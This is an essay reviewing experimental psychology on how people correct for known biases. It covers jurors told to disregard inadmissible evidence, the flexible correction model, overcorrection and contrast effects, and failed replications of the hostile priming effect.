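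The meta-analysis in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes the effect of evidence that jurors had been told to disregard as small but "quite robust". The effect persisted whichever side the evidence favoured. For evidence against the defendant, it was stronger when the trial judge gave no reason for the exclusion or said only that the evidence was illegal. This agrees with the experiment by Kassin and Sommers, though the studies in a meta-analysis differ in many ways besides the wording of the instruction.

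The Stetson piece draws on a legal brief that argued for editing police interrogation tapes before jurors hear them. To support its case, it quotes Sklansky's remark that instructions about evidence "do not work". Sklansky was stating the conventional view to reject it. He concluded that the instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others. The meta-analysis is compatible with his conclusion, because an instruction can remove much of an influence and still leave a reliable effect.

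A more recent set of experiments gives a better idea of the amounts involved. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, had 1,432 Americans listen to a deliberately ambiguous case about the theft of $5,200 from an employer's safe. Some also heard about an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted the theft. They reported their results as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of guilty votes for every vote of not guilty. If the odds are o, the share of guilty votes is

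p = o / (1 + o).

Without the wiretap, the odds of a guilty vote were 1.28, so the share of guilty votes was 1.28 / 2.28, or about 56%. The wiretap multiplied the odds by 12.52, to about 16, which raised the share to 94%. The same conversion gives the approximate results for the four instructions.

| What jurors heard | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
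| Wiretap, plain instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, explanation that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, warning that disregarding it is hard and a request to make an effort | 75% |
| Wiretap, bonus of $0.50 for matching the majority of jurors who never heard it | 75% |

The plain instruction removed about a third of the 38-point rise, and the request to make an effort removed about half. Engel and colleagues collected the groups in separate waves, so the comparisons are less secure than if they had randomly assigned a single pool of participants to all six versions. Still, all four instructions lowered convictions but left them clearly higher than without the wiretap.

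The bonus is a flawed test of whether people can ignore the wiretap when they have a reason to. Because 56% of the jurors who never heard the wiretap voted guilty, a guilty vote earned the bonus. A juror who correctly estimated the unexposed majority would have convicted, so the 75% in this group does not show how many people tried to ignore the confession and failed.

The explanation about constitutional rights did no better than the plain instruction, which seems to conflict with Dietvorst and Simonsohn's result. But Engel and colleagues told jurors that the recording was illegal, whereas Dietvorst and Simonsohn described what would happen if courts tolerated illegal searches. Jurors may need a reason to care about the rule beyond hearing that someone broke it.

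Engel and colleagues expected evidence of earlier crimes to bias jurors, and tested five versions of it, including a conviction for theft at the same workplace. None significantly raised the rate of guilty verdicts. In the 2026 journal version, they cautiously describe this as a failure to show an effect. When they asked jurors to make an effort to disregard an earlier conviction, about 40% voted guilty, compared with 56% of those who had heard nothing about it. That looks like an unneeded correction, but the difference was not significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons.

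The same problem affects a newer attempt to improve on the standard instruction. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, used a shooting in a bar and told mock jurors about the defendant's old criminal conviction. They tested four additions to the instruction:

- the defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had brought up the conviction;
- the trial judge explained that a conviction so old was less relevant;
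- jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence;
- jurors gave advice to future jurors on how to do so.

In a first study with 322 people, only all four together had a significant effect. The estimated chance of a vote to acquit was 48% with none of them and 60% with all four.

A second trial, with 624 people, compared the full package with the plain instruction, with no instruction, and with a version that left the conviction out. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the package helped, because the odds of a guilty vote were 1.47 times as high with the plain instruction as with the package. The difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.049), and the four groups did not differ reliably in the overall comparison. More importantly, hearing about the old conviction had not detectably raised guilty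 votes, so there was little or no bias to remove. The package group convicted less often than any other group, including jurors who never heard about the conviction. In the speech, the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution's case was weak, which may simply have given jurors another reason to acquit.

### What to tell a jury

Wegener and Petty, with Monique Fleming, applied their research on correction to the courtroom in 1999. They argued that procedural and legal motives, as well as a wish to be accurate, can lead jurors to correct their judgments. A juror might correct for evidence she believes if she thinks using it would be unfair to the defendant. Some of Kassin and Sommers's jurors had this motive, since convictions fell from 79% to 55% even when the only objection to the recording was legal.

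*Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the flexible correction model to jury instructions. In this model, people adjust their judgments to counter the bias they believe they have. If the model is right, a trial judge can affect jurors' corrections by changing what they believe about the evidence's influence. Jurors told only to "disregard that remark" have to guess how far it has moved them, and a sterner instruction may only make them adjust more. The practical advice is therefore to explain why using the evidence would be wrong and what effect it is likely to have, without exaggerating that effect.

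Appeals to principle do not always help jurors disregard evidence. In a dissertation on prejudicial evidence, McCowan wrote instructions inspired by moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns, and found that they failed in most cases.

A warning about motives has a better record. Sandberg and colleagues describe two studies by Fein and others in which jurors came to suspect the motives of whoever introduced the evidence. The defence lawyer questioned the press's motives in a newspaper article in one study, and the prosecutor's motives during a courtroom objection in the other. Both times, verdicts resembled those of jurors who had never received the information. A trial judge could not give this warning without appearing biased, so it has to come from an opponent, as it would in an AI debate. But similar verdicts don't prove that jurors removed the information's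 influence, since distrust of the prosecutor could also have lowered their opinion of the rest of his case.

### Does correction take effort?

Motivation does not explain every failure to disregard evidence. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reports experiments in which trial judges, who apply the rules for a living, also struggled to ignore such information. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found in two experiments that mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual, though they had the same duty to ignore both. Unusual details may be more memorable, but jurors may also have thought them more telling.

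The classic evidence that correction takes effort comes from outside the courtroom. In 1990 Leonard Martin, John Seta and Rick Crelia reported three experiments in which they conspicuously brought a trait to participants' minds, then asked for their impression of someone whose behaviour was ambiguous. People in this situation usually show contrast, meaning that they see less of the trait in the person. In the first experiment, distracted participants showed assimilation instead, meaning that they saw more of it. In the second, participants also showed assimilation if they believed they shared responsibility for the ratings with others, a belief that tends to make people work less hard. In the third, participants low in need for cognition, who dislike effortful thinking, showed assimilation, while those high in it showed contrast.

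The result fits an account in which the trait influences the impression with little effort, but removing that influence takes work. In the earlier notation, the remaining error B − C is positive in assimilation and negative in contrast. If distraction shrinks the correction C without changing the initial bias B, an error that would have been negative can become positive. The experimenters reduced effort in three different ways, so a peculiarity of one distracting task can't explain all three results. However, the participants who worked harder did not necessarily judge better, since if contrast results from correcting too much, they had replaced one error with another.

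Khan and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Sczesny and Kühnen on the stereotype that men make more competent leaders. Participants under cognitive load (a second task that took up part of their attention) rated men as more competent than women, while those without the load rated them equally. Nobody had told either group to correct for the stereotype, so the participants without the load seem to have done it on their own.

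A serious objection to reading these studies as evidence about the ability to adjust is that a person with a second task may never have noticed the bias. She would then make no correction, even if correcting a bias she knew about were effortless. The conspicuous traits in the experiments by Martin and colleagues do not rule this out, because participants can notice a word without noticing its effect on their impression. The other two ways of lowering effort do not rule it out either, since people who work less hard at a judgment presumably also spend less time looking for biases in it.

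Distraction could also increase the initial bias. Sandberg and colleagues summarise a theory of ironic mental processes, which holds that a person with little spare attention becomes more sensitive to a thought she is trying to suppress. A juror following complicated testimony and a long list of instructions might then be more influenced by the forbidden remark because she tried to ignore it. In the notation above, B would rise while C stayed the same, and the final judgment would look the same as if she had corrected too little.

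An experiment on jurors could separate these explanations. The trial judge would tell the jurors which evidence to disregard and which way it was likely to push them, and the experimenters would check that they had understood. Half of the jurors would then have to keep an eight-digit number in mind while reaching their verdicts. A group that never heard the evidence would do the same, to show how remembering the number affects verdicts by itself. If remembering the number made the warned jurors rely more on the forbidden evidence, failure to notice the evidence's influence could not be the reason. To tell a weaker correction from a stronger bias, the experimenters would also need jurors who heard the evidence but were not told to disregard it, some with the number to remember and some without.

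## Direction: correcting by one's own theory of the bias

People who try to correct a biased judgment usually have to guess which way the bias pushed them. Trial judges rarely tell jurors which way inadmissible evidence is likely to sway them, and outside a courtroom people seldom get even a warning. According to the flexible correction model, which the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty developed in the 1990s, people adjust against the bias they believe they have, whatever its true direction or size.

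Suppose a woman looks at photographs of Hawaii, and a colleague then asks her to rate the weather in Indianapolis. She may suspect that the photographs have made Indianapolis seem dreary, and raise her rating. If he instead asks how enjoyable it would be to work in a Honolulu hotel, she may suspect that the photographs have made the job seem better than it is, and lower her rating. She corrects in opposite directions because her naive theory of how the photographs affect her judgment differs between the two questions.

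### The steps of the model

Petty and colleagues listed the steps of correction in their 1998 paper. A person must first be motivated and able to look for biases, and must find a possible bias. She then needs a theory of its direction and size, which she may already hold or may make up on the spot. Finally, she must be motivated and able to adjust her judgment in line with that theory. Motivation and ability are required for both the search and the adjustment because someone can be keen to look for a bias but then too tired or busy to correct for it.

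This is close to Wilson and Brekke's chain of conditions, but they asked what a correction needs to succeed, so their chain requires the person to know the direction and size of the bias. Wegener and Petty asked what people do when they try to correct. A belief about the bias is enough to prompt a correction, and a false belief can do so as easily as a true one.

Thinking hard about the subject of a judgment does not replace these steps. Petty and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in a pleasant or neutral mood. The pleasant mood made them like the product more, even when the product was relevant to them and they thought about it carefully. In that case, the mood gave them more favourable thoughts about the product, which improved their attitude. Careful thought did not remove the bias because the students were thinking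 about the product and had no reason to think about their mood.

Under the model, people need not be aware of how they correct their judgments. Petty and colleagues note that people may be able to state a theory of bias but not describe how they used it, or which of several theories they used. They also suggest that a correction becomes less conscious with practice. A teacher who has marked down her favourite pupils for twenty years to correct for favouritism may no longer notice doing it.

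### Why opposite theories should produce opposite corrections

The earlier notation, in which a judgment J is the true value T plus the bias B, makes the model's main prediction precise. Suppose the context is pleasant, like the photographs of Hawaii, so that a positive B is assimilation and a negative B is contrast. Let E be the bias the person expects. If she is motivated and able to correct, she subtracts E, and her final judgment is

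T + B − E.

Suppose two people have the same true value of 5. One expects assimilation of one point (E = +1), and the other expects contrast of one point (E = −1).

| Actual bias B | Uncorrected judgment | Judgment of the person who expects assimilation | Judgment of the person who expects contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (assimilation) | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 0 (none) | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| −1 (contrast) | 4 | 3 | 5 |

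The two people end up two points apart in every row, because B is the same for both and drops out of the difference:

(T + B + 1) − (T + B − 1) = 2.

An experimenter who knows their theories can therefore predict which of them will give the higher rating without knowing the actual bias. But each person's rating is accurate only in the row where her theory is true, and when there is no bias, both make an unneeded correction.

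### The set/reset model

When Wegener and Petty began this work, the leading explanations of correction came from experiments on priming. In a typical experiment, participants saw a word such as "reckless" in one task and then, in a seemingly unrelated task, formed an impression of a man who sailed alone across an ocean, which could equally be seen as reckless or adventurous. Participants who did not connect the two tasks usually saw him as more reckless (assimilation), while those who remembered the word often saw him as less reckless (contrast).

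The psychologist Leonard Martin explained this with the set/reset model. People normally interpret ambiguous behaviour with whatever concept is already in mind. If they realise that the concept came from somewhere else, they avoid it and look for another that fits the behaviour. "Adventurous" fits the sailor well, so their impression moves away from "reckless". Finding a new concept takes effort, so tired or distracted people should skip it and show assimilation. In the three experiments by Martin, Seta and Crelia, people who made less effort did show assimilation, which is strong evidence for the model. The model also explains contrast without assuming that people have any view about how words affect their impressions.

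Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, found a gap in that evidence. Avoiding a concept should only remove its influence, so the impression should return to neutral and go past it only if the replacement concept has the opposite meaning. Martin and his colleagues could not check this, because they compared people exposed to a positive trait with people exposed to a negative one and had no group exposed to neither. When the positive group gave the lower ratings, at least one group must have gone past neutral, but the experiments don't show which.

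### The inclusion/exclusion model

In Schwarz and Bless's broader account, people judge something by forming a temporary mental picture of it from whatever comes to mind and comparing that picture with a standard. Information they include in the picture produces assimilation, while information they exclude can produce contrast, either because the picture lacks it or because it becomes part of the standard.

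They tested this with Richard von Weizsäcker, the widely admired president of West Germany. He had belonged to the Christian Democratic Party for more than twenty years, but his office required him to stay out of party politics. Some participants first answered which party he belonged to, others answered which office set him apart from party politics, and a third group answered no question about him. All of them then rated the politicians of a party on a scale from 1 to 11. Each group had about twenty people.

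| Question participants answered first | Rating of Christian Democrats | Rating of Social Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Which party he belonged to | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| No question about him | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Which office set him apart | 3.4 | 6.2 |

The same man raised the Christian Democrats' rating by 1.3 points when the question placed him inside the party and lowered it by 1.8 when the question placed him outside. If participants had been using him as a standard of comparison, the Social Democrats' rating should have fallen too. It did not, so Schwarz and Bless concluded that participants had left him out of their idea of his party.

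Another of their experiments did produce a change of standard. Participants who first named politicians involved in the Barschel affair, a West German scandal comparable to Watergate, trusted politicians in general less (3.4, against 5.0 for participants who had not yet thought about it). But they trusted three particular politicians who had nothing to do with the scandal slightly more (5.6, against 4.9). Each group had only eight people, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but both shifts fit the model. The guilty politicians belong to the category "politicians", so thinking of them lowers trust in the category. Because they can't be part of the impression of a different person, they serve instead as a standard that makes that person look more honest.

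In this model, people include whatever seems relevant unless something prompts them to exclude it. They may exclude information because it doesn't belong to the thing they are judging, because it came to mind only through an irrelevant earlier task, or because the conversation makes using it again inappropriate. Only the second case is a correction in the sense used here. Exclusion takes extra effort, so assimilation should be more common than contrast, and distraction should make assimilation more likely.

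One strength of the model is that exclusion doesn't require any theory of direction. Someone who builds a judgment out of separate parts can leave one out without knowing which way it would have moved the total. In a study of German adults, Schwarz and colleagues asked about happiness with marriage and then about happiness with life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.67. The correlation fell to 0.18 when a joint introduction presented marriage and life in general as two separate topics, and to 0.20 when the second question explicitly asked about life aside from the relationship. In both cases, people seem to have answered about the rest of their lives, so they did not have to work out whether their marriages had raised or lowered their ratings, or by how much.

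The flexible correction model is more useful when a judgment has no biased part to leave out. If the photographs of Hawaii have affected the woman's judgment of Indianapolis, they have changed what she thinks of as good weather. She hasn't counted Hawaii's sunshine as a fact about Indianapolis, so she has nothing to leave out and can only estimate the change.

### Correcting for contrast

In both the set/reset model and the inclusion/exclusion model's account of correction, people who try to resist a context's influence move their judgments away from it. Petty and Wegener challenged this in a 1993 paper subtitled *Correcting for Context-Induced Contrast*. If people choose the direction of correction using their own theory of the bias, those who expect the context to push their judgments away from it (contrast) should correct by moving towards it.

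Their first experiment examined participants' theories of bias. Participants believed that a context could naturally produce either assimilation or contrast, depending on which things they were comparing. The second experiment used a context that people expected to produce contrast, and it did so when participants were not asked to correct for it. When the experimenters told participants to correct for the context, ratings moved towards it.

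*Causal Uncertainty and Correction of Judgments* (Vaughn and Weary, 2003) describes research in which people believed that thinking about the weather in tropical holiday resorts makes the weather in the American Midwest seem less desirable. Participants were instructed to correct for the resorts' influence but were not told its direction. They raised their ratings of the Midwest, as their theory implied.

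Petty and Wegener's third experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had changed how they used the rating scale rather than their opinions, for instance by deciding that a 6 would now stand for "ordinary". In the fourth experiment, subtler cues produced the same corrections, which suggests that participants were not just doing what they thought an explicit instruction required.

These findings also affect how to interpret the evidence that contrast takes effort, because people who show contrast may have tried to resist an influence or may simply have made a comparison without correcting anything. Bless and Schwarz (2010) later argued that "assimilation" and "contrast" describe only the direction of an influence, not how it came about. In their example of contrast, watching very attractive actors on television can make a person's own partner seem less attractive. This can happen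 without the viewer correcting for anything, and a viewer who did want to correct would have to raise her opinion of her partner.

The inclusion/exclusion model easily explains the initial contrast in Petty and Wegener's result. Hawaii is not in the Midwest, so people exclude it and use it as a standard. The correction is harder to explain. In the model, people who realise that Hawaii came to mind for an irrelevant reason exclude it, but these people have already excluded it. A defender could add a step in which people also stop using Hawaii as a standard, which would raise the rating of the Midwest again. The two models would still make different predictions about people whom the context had not biased. If Hawaii had no effect as a standard, dropping it should not change their ratings, but people who subtract an expected bias will change their ratings anyway.

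In their 1998 paper, Petty and colleagues cite Wegener and Petty's 1995 article, subtitled *The Role of Naive Theories in Corrections for Perceived Bias*, as showing that people's corrections matched their theories in both direction and magnitude, and that some corrections created a bias where there had been none. The 1998 experiments extended the second finding to persuasion. Readers who had not been swayed by a speaker's likability still corrected for it when asked. This is hard to explain as the removal of information or feelings that came from the context, because the context had contributed none.

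### A case worked through in numbers

Vaughn and Weary's first study repeated the task with Midwestern weather and reported enough figures to follow the model's steps separately. To measure people's theory of the bias, they ran a pilot study in which 29 people rated how being in their dream holiday spot would affect the pleasantness of an ordinary place, from −4 (less pleasant) to +4 (more pleasant). The average was −2.34, so people expected contrast. People who correct for it should therefore rate the Midwest higher, but the pilot can't show by how many points, because it used a different scale from the later weather ratings.

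In the study, 49 students rated the weather in Indianapolis, Kansas City and Des Moines from 1 to 9 without mention of the tropics. Their average rating was 4.86, close to the middle of the scale. Another 195 students first thought about the Bahamas, Hawaii and Jamaica. Some of them then read the conditional warning from *The smell of bias* and had to decide for themselves whether anything needed correcting.

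Vaughn and Weary expected the warning to work mainly on people high in causal uncertainty, a lasting doubt about one's ability to understand why things happen. They measured it with a 14-item questionnaire on which the students averaged 35.6, with a standard deviation of 10.1. From their regression one can calculate the gap between warned and unwarned students at different levels of this doubt. They coded the warning as +1 and its absence as −1, so the gap is twice the coefficient they report. It was 2 × 0.46 = 0.92 for students two standard deviations above the average in uncertainty, and 2 × (−0.29) = −0.58 for those two below it. The regression line is straight, so the gap for the average student lies halfway between:

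(0.92 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.17.

| Causal uncertainty score | How much higher warned students rated the Midwest, in standard deviations of the rating |
|---|---|
| 55.8 (very high) | 0.92 |
| 35.6 (average) | 0.17 |
| 15.5 (very low) | −0.58 |

The very uncertain students raised their ratings by almost a full standard deviation, in the direction the theory implied. Students of average uncertainty barely changed theirs. The drop among the least uncertain students was not statistically significant. Few students can have been at either extreme, so the figures there depend heavily on the assumption that the relationship is a straight line.

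People's uncertainty was unrelated to their theory in the pilot study. The confident students therefore probably also thought that dreaming of Jamaica makes Kansas City look worse, but did not suspect that this had just happened to them, or did not care. In the model's terms, they had a theory but stopped at an earlier step. The average student's weak response also gives some independent support to the claim in *The smell of bias* that conditional warnings do little when an influence is not conspicuous. Independent support matters here because that paper's first author has a record of fraud.

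In a second study, Vaughn and Weary tested 73 students on a different bias. People tend to think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words that begin with R are easier to recall. Very uncertain students again corrected when they read the conditional warning. They also felt more uncertain than the others, and adjusting their answers made them feel somewhat less so. Nobody had told them whether their adjustments were right, so a person's relief after correcting is poor evidence that the correction was needed or done well.

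### When the theory is wrong

A person's theory of a bias can be true in general and still be wrong about the bias's direction in a particular case. Most people would probably agree that thinking about a political scandal makes them more cynical about politicians. In the Barschel experiment, thinking about the scandal lowered the rating of politicians in general by 1.6 points but raised the rating of the three individual politicians outside the scandal by 0.7.

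Suppose someone who has just been thinking about the scandal has to rate one of these three. Her true value is 4.9 and her rating is 5.6. To be fair to him, she remembers that scandals make people cynical and adds back the 1.6 points she believes the scandal took off her rating. Her corrected rating is 7.2, which is 2.3 points too high and more than triples her original error of 0.7. Petty and colleagues mention the possibility that correction enlarges a bias when people think the opposite bias is at work.

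Knowing more about biases doesn't necessarily protect her, since what she knows about scandals is true. She would have to notice that a scandal affects a rating of one politician differently from a rating of the whole profession. Few people are likely to know this, and an hour of introspection won't reveal it.

### When people have no theory

The model predicts that a person who has no idea something could sway her will not correct for it. In *When the expectations from a message will not be realized*, Handley, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) tested this by measuring each participant's own theory. Participants read that a new herbal drink, described as simulated alcohol, tended to put people in either a good or a bad mood. They then drank some, though it was only orange juice and flat tonic water, and reported how it had made them feel. They also rated how much they agreed with several statements,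 including one that people are likely to experience the mood they expect.

Participants who did not believe that expectations shape moods reported feelings in line with the message they had read. The message made no difference to the feelings reported by those who held this belief. Nobody had asked either group to correct for the message, so the believers seem to have discounted it on their own.

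The first experiment had only 21 participants, and its result for reported feelings just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), although the result for how many drinks they would want was clearer. Handley and colleagues also measured participants' theories after they had reported their feelings, so the reports might have influenced the theories. But someone who had just felt the promised mood would presumably become more inclined to think that people feel what they expect to feel. Instead, the message had the strongest effect on people who rejected that idea.

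Under the model, a person who learns that she is biased but not how may invent a theory of the bias. The instruction in Petty and Wegener's experiments did not tell students the direction of the bias, but they still corrected in a consistent direction, and their theory happened to fit the actual bias. Someone who invents a theory for an unfamiliar influence, such as a debating tactic she has never met, has no particular reason to expect that it will fit.

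### When two biases pull in opposite directions

Before drinking, participants in Handley and colleagues' first experiment also spent ten minutes writing to a friend about something that had frustrated or angered them. The experimenters wanted them to blame the resulting bad mood on the drink, so they did not ask how the letter had made them feel. If participants had read the cheerful message, it raised their ratings of the drink while their bad mood lowered them.

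Say that the message adds 3 points and the letter takes off 4. The total bias is

B = 3 − 4 = −1.

If she suspects only the message and corrects for it perfectly, she subtracts 3 and is left with an error of −4. Her theory was right in direction and exactly right in size, but her judgment is worse than before, because the two influences had been nearly cancelling out. In general, removing the first of two biases, B₁ and B₂, helps only if

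|B₂| < |B₁ + B₂|.

When two biases distort a judgment in the same direction, removing one always makes the judgment more accurate. If they oppose each other, removing one helps only if it is more than twice as large as the one that remains.

The judge in an AI debate normally faces opposing influences, since both debaters are trying to sway him. If he fully discounts one debater's rhetoric and overlooks the other's, he may end up further from the truth than if he had discounted neither.

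### When someone else supplies the theory

People can also form a theory of bias in response to a warning or a hint. *Be yourself, image is nothing*, a study of advertisements shown in sequence, tested whether an advertisement could prompt viewers to correct for bias. In one experiment, an advertisement's tagline pointed out that a product's endorser can bias viewers. In another, the same endorser appeared in a series of advertisements for different products, which hinted at the problem. Such corrections can reduce or even reverse the usual effect of the earlier advertisements.

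The flexible correction model applies equally to theories that people work out themselves and theories they accept from others, so Wegener and colleagues could recommend that trial judges tell jurors what effect a piece of evidence is likely to have. Whoever supplies the theory can therefore choose the direction of the correction. An advertiser who warns viewers about celebrity endorsements presumably hopes that they will think less of a competitor's celebrity. A debater who tells the judge that his opponent is making a weak argument sound strong names both an influence and its direction, and he benefits if the judge corrects for it, whether or not the judge was biased.

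### Can the model explain any result?

The model can't be wrong if its supporters can explain any result after the fact. If ratings rise after a warning, they can say that people expected the influence to lower them. They can say the opposite if ratings fall, and if ratings don't change, they can say that people had no theory or not enough motivation.

Researchers can test the model by measuring people's theories separately and predicting the direction of correction before looking at the results. Petty and Wegener first established which effects people expected, then chose a context for which people expected contrast. Vaughn and Weary used a pilot group to measure theories beforehand. The model would have failed these tests if people who expected contrast had moved further from the context. Handley and colleagues went further and compared individuals who had different theories about the same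 influence. This guards against a group average that hides people who believe the opposite.

This answer has a weakness, because Petty and colleagues allow that people may not know which of their theories they used. If a measured theory failed to predict a correction, a supporter could reply that the person had used a different, unreported theory. The allowance is reasonable, given how poorly people explain their own choices, but using it to excuse every failed prediction would bring back the original objection. Strong support for the model comes only from studies that measured a theory and then found the correction it predicted.

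Two decades after the first experiments, Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research in *The Flexible Correction Model*. They contrasted theory-based correction with "subtraction" accounts, in which people take away the reactions they attribute to the context. They noted that subtraction accounts were designed for the assimilation typical of early priming experiments, whereas theory-based correction can correct for contrast just as readily. In a second review, *Setting aside mood-biased thoughts and judgements*, Chien, Hsiao and colleagues (2019) added that people can correct for anything they regard as biasing, even if it doesn't fit neatly into an account of what they included in or excluded from a mental picture. Their main example was mood, but they granted that the rival accounts can also explain many mood effects.

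Wegener and Petty co-wrote both reviews, so neither review is an independent assessment of the model. The independent evidence is more limited. Handley and colleagues came from other research groups, but their clearest test of individual theories began with 21 people. Vaughn and Weary had a much larger sample, but they worked at Ohio State University, where Petty taught, and reused his task. Corrections for contrast, which best distinguish the model from its rivals, have received less attention outside the laboratory. Chien and Hsiao noted in *Bias Correction for Contextual Contrast* that no earlier consumer research had examined whether people make these corrections without being told to.

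## Size: why corrections fall short or overshoot

A person who knows the direction of her bias still has to decide how much to correct her judgment. Suppose a wine judge sees the price of an expensive bottle before she scores it. She believes that a high price makes wine seem better, and she is probably right about the direction. But she can't tell from her score of 88 out of 100 how many points are due to the price.

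The direction of a bias is easier to know than its size because it often stays the same from one case to the next. If high prices nearly always make a wine seem better, she can assume that they do so for each bottle. The size of the effect may depend on how expensive the bottle was, how long she looked at the label and how distinctive the wine is, so last week's bias is a poor guide to today's. Her correction doesn't have to be exact, though, because any correction in the right direction helps if it is less than twice the bias.

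She could avoid the estimate if someone poured the wine again among unmarked glasses and she scored it afresh. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, call this method correction by recomputation. It works only if a person has uncontaminated information for a new judgment. Otherwise she has to correct by adjustment, moving her answer in the opposite direction to the presumed influence. To do that, she needs a belief about both the direction and the strength of the influence.

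### When a reminder reverses an influence

People who notice a prime do not always remove exactly its influence. In several experiments in the summary that Econlib reproduces, they overcorrected and showed contrast, meaning that their ratings were further from the prime than those of people who never saw it.

Leonard Martin produced such a reversal in 1986 by interrupting some participants during the priming task and letting others believe they had finished it. Both groups saw the same material, but the interrupted participants showed assimilation and the others showed contrast. In 1987 Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh found that contrast was more likely among people who could recall the priming sentences. Neither experiment shows that remembering the prime causes contrast, because Martin did not vary memory and Lombardi and colleagues only measured it. People who think harder about a judgment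 may both show contrast and remember more of the priming sentences.

Strack and colleagues therefore manipulated memory directly. They played 83 students a tape of ten words, each followed by a tone, and had them say whether the tone was high or low and write down the word. Some students heard four words that suggested friendliness, and others heard four that suggested dishonourable conduct. After a task with numbers, half the students answered questions that reminded them of the tones, such as how many of the words had been adjectives. All the students then heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gives exam questions to a friend afraid of failing for a second time, and rated Thomas's likeability from 1 to 9.

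| Group | Friendly words | Dishonourable words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

The friendly words led to ratings 1.15 points higher than the dishonourable words did without the reminder, but 1.35 points lower with it. The reminded students had heard the same story about Thomas, yet the words still affected their ratings about as much as they affected the other students' ratings.

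No group heard neutral words, so the true value T is unknown. But if the friendly words didn't lower the unreminded students' ratings and the dishonourable words didn't raise them, T lies between 4.95 and 6.10. In that case, students reminded of the dishonourable words overcorrected, because their rating of 6.95 is at least 0.85 too high. Students reminded of the friendly words may have corrected too much, too little or exactly enough, because their rating of 5.60 falls inside the range.

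Even the 0.85 is uncertain, because each group had only about 20 people and the reminder may have raised ratings in general. The two reminded groups averaged 6.28 and the others 5.53, a difference that was just short of statistical significance. A group with neutral words and a reminder would have shown whether reminding alone makes people rate Thomas more kindly.

The corrections were also uneven. Ratings were 2.00 points higher with the reminder after dishonourable words, but only 0.50 lower with it after friendly ones. Strack and colleagues suggest that people already presume others to be fairly decent, so they expect favourable information to sway their judgment less and correct less for it.

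Students also described Thomas in their own words, and two raters scored how positive the descriptions were. The reminder removed the influence of the words on these descriptions without reversing it (2.55 after friendly words and 2.57 after dishonourable ones, on a five-point scale). This result doesn't fit neatly with either of two explanations. If the students had only shifted their answers on the rating scale, their descriptions should still have shown the original influence, and if they had formed a new and opposite impression of Thomas, the descriptions should have reversed too.

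### Correction or comparison

Contrast can also arise without any correction. Someone who has just thought about dishonourable people may find Thomas likeable by comparison. On this reading, the reminder made the word stand out as a standard, and the students can't have overcorrected because they never tried to correct. Decoster and Claypool (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Priming Effects on Impression Formation*, pooled the evidence for comparison and for deliberate correction separately and found a significant average effect for each. Both push impressions away from the prime, so you can't tell from the direction of a shift which one produced it.

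Distraction is a better test of whether contrast comes from comparison or correction. Comparing two things takes little effort, so a second task should eliminate only the contrast that comes from correction. In experiments, people under mental load still showed contrast when the prime was the name of an extreme character such as Dracula, but not when it was a trait word such as "malevolent". Strack and colleagues used trait words, and the experiments by Martin, Seta and Crelia, in which distracted people showed assimilation, also support correction. Correction is therefore the more likely explanation for the reversal Strack and colleagues found, though they did not distract their participants.

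Overcorrection can also be tested with a bias that starts as contrast, because correcting it too far should produce assimilation. In four studies, Weary, Tobin and Reich examined how expectations about an outcome affect judgments of a person's character. When the expectation was clearly separate from the information about the person, distracted participants judged the person in contrast to it. Undistracted participants overcorrected, and their judgments ended up closer to the expectation. Comparison can explain the contrast but not the assimilation.

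Comparison also does not easily explain a result from earlier consumer research that Meyers-Levy and Tybout describe in *Context Effects at Encoding and Judgment in Consumption Settings*. People read an advertisement for a new restaurant that mentioned what used to be on the site. When it had been another restaurant, people liked the new one more if the old one had been good, however hard they thought about it. When it had been a clothing store, people who put in little effort liked the restaurant more if the store had been attractive, but those who thought harder liked it more if the store had been less attractive, even though a clothing store is an odd standard for judging a restaurant.

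Meyers-Levy and Tybout say that people trying to remove an inappropriate influence are prone to overadjusting. One plausible reason is source confusion. Liking that comes from the store feels the same as liking that comes from the menu, so someone determined to discard all the liking that came from the store will probably also discard some that came from the menu.

### Replications of the priming effect

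All of this assumes that primes sway people. In a much-cited 1979 experiment, Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had students unscramble sentences, some of which described hostile acts. The students then read about Donald, who did things that might or might not be hostile, such as insisting that a waitress replace all the silverware. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. The experiment had 96 participants, four in each of 24 conditions.

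McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the central comparison with research teams in several countries. Their main analysis covered 5,610 participants at 22 sites. The hostile sentences raised ratings of the man by 0.08 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.16. On a second measure, the hostility of a list of ambiguous acts, the estimated effect was 0.08 points in the opposite direction. Wyer, who advised on the replication, had suggested that the original article's statistics might contain an error.

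The replication took place in lecture halls, where distraction might have weakened the effect. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues therefore tested people in laboratories at 29 sites in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*. Each site also wrote and pretested its own sentences and story, in case the standard ones were dated or did not suit local students. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations with the standard materials and 0.05 with the local ones, and neither differed significantly from zero.

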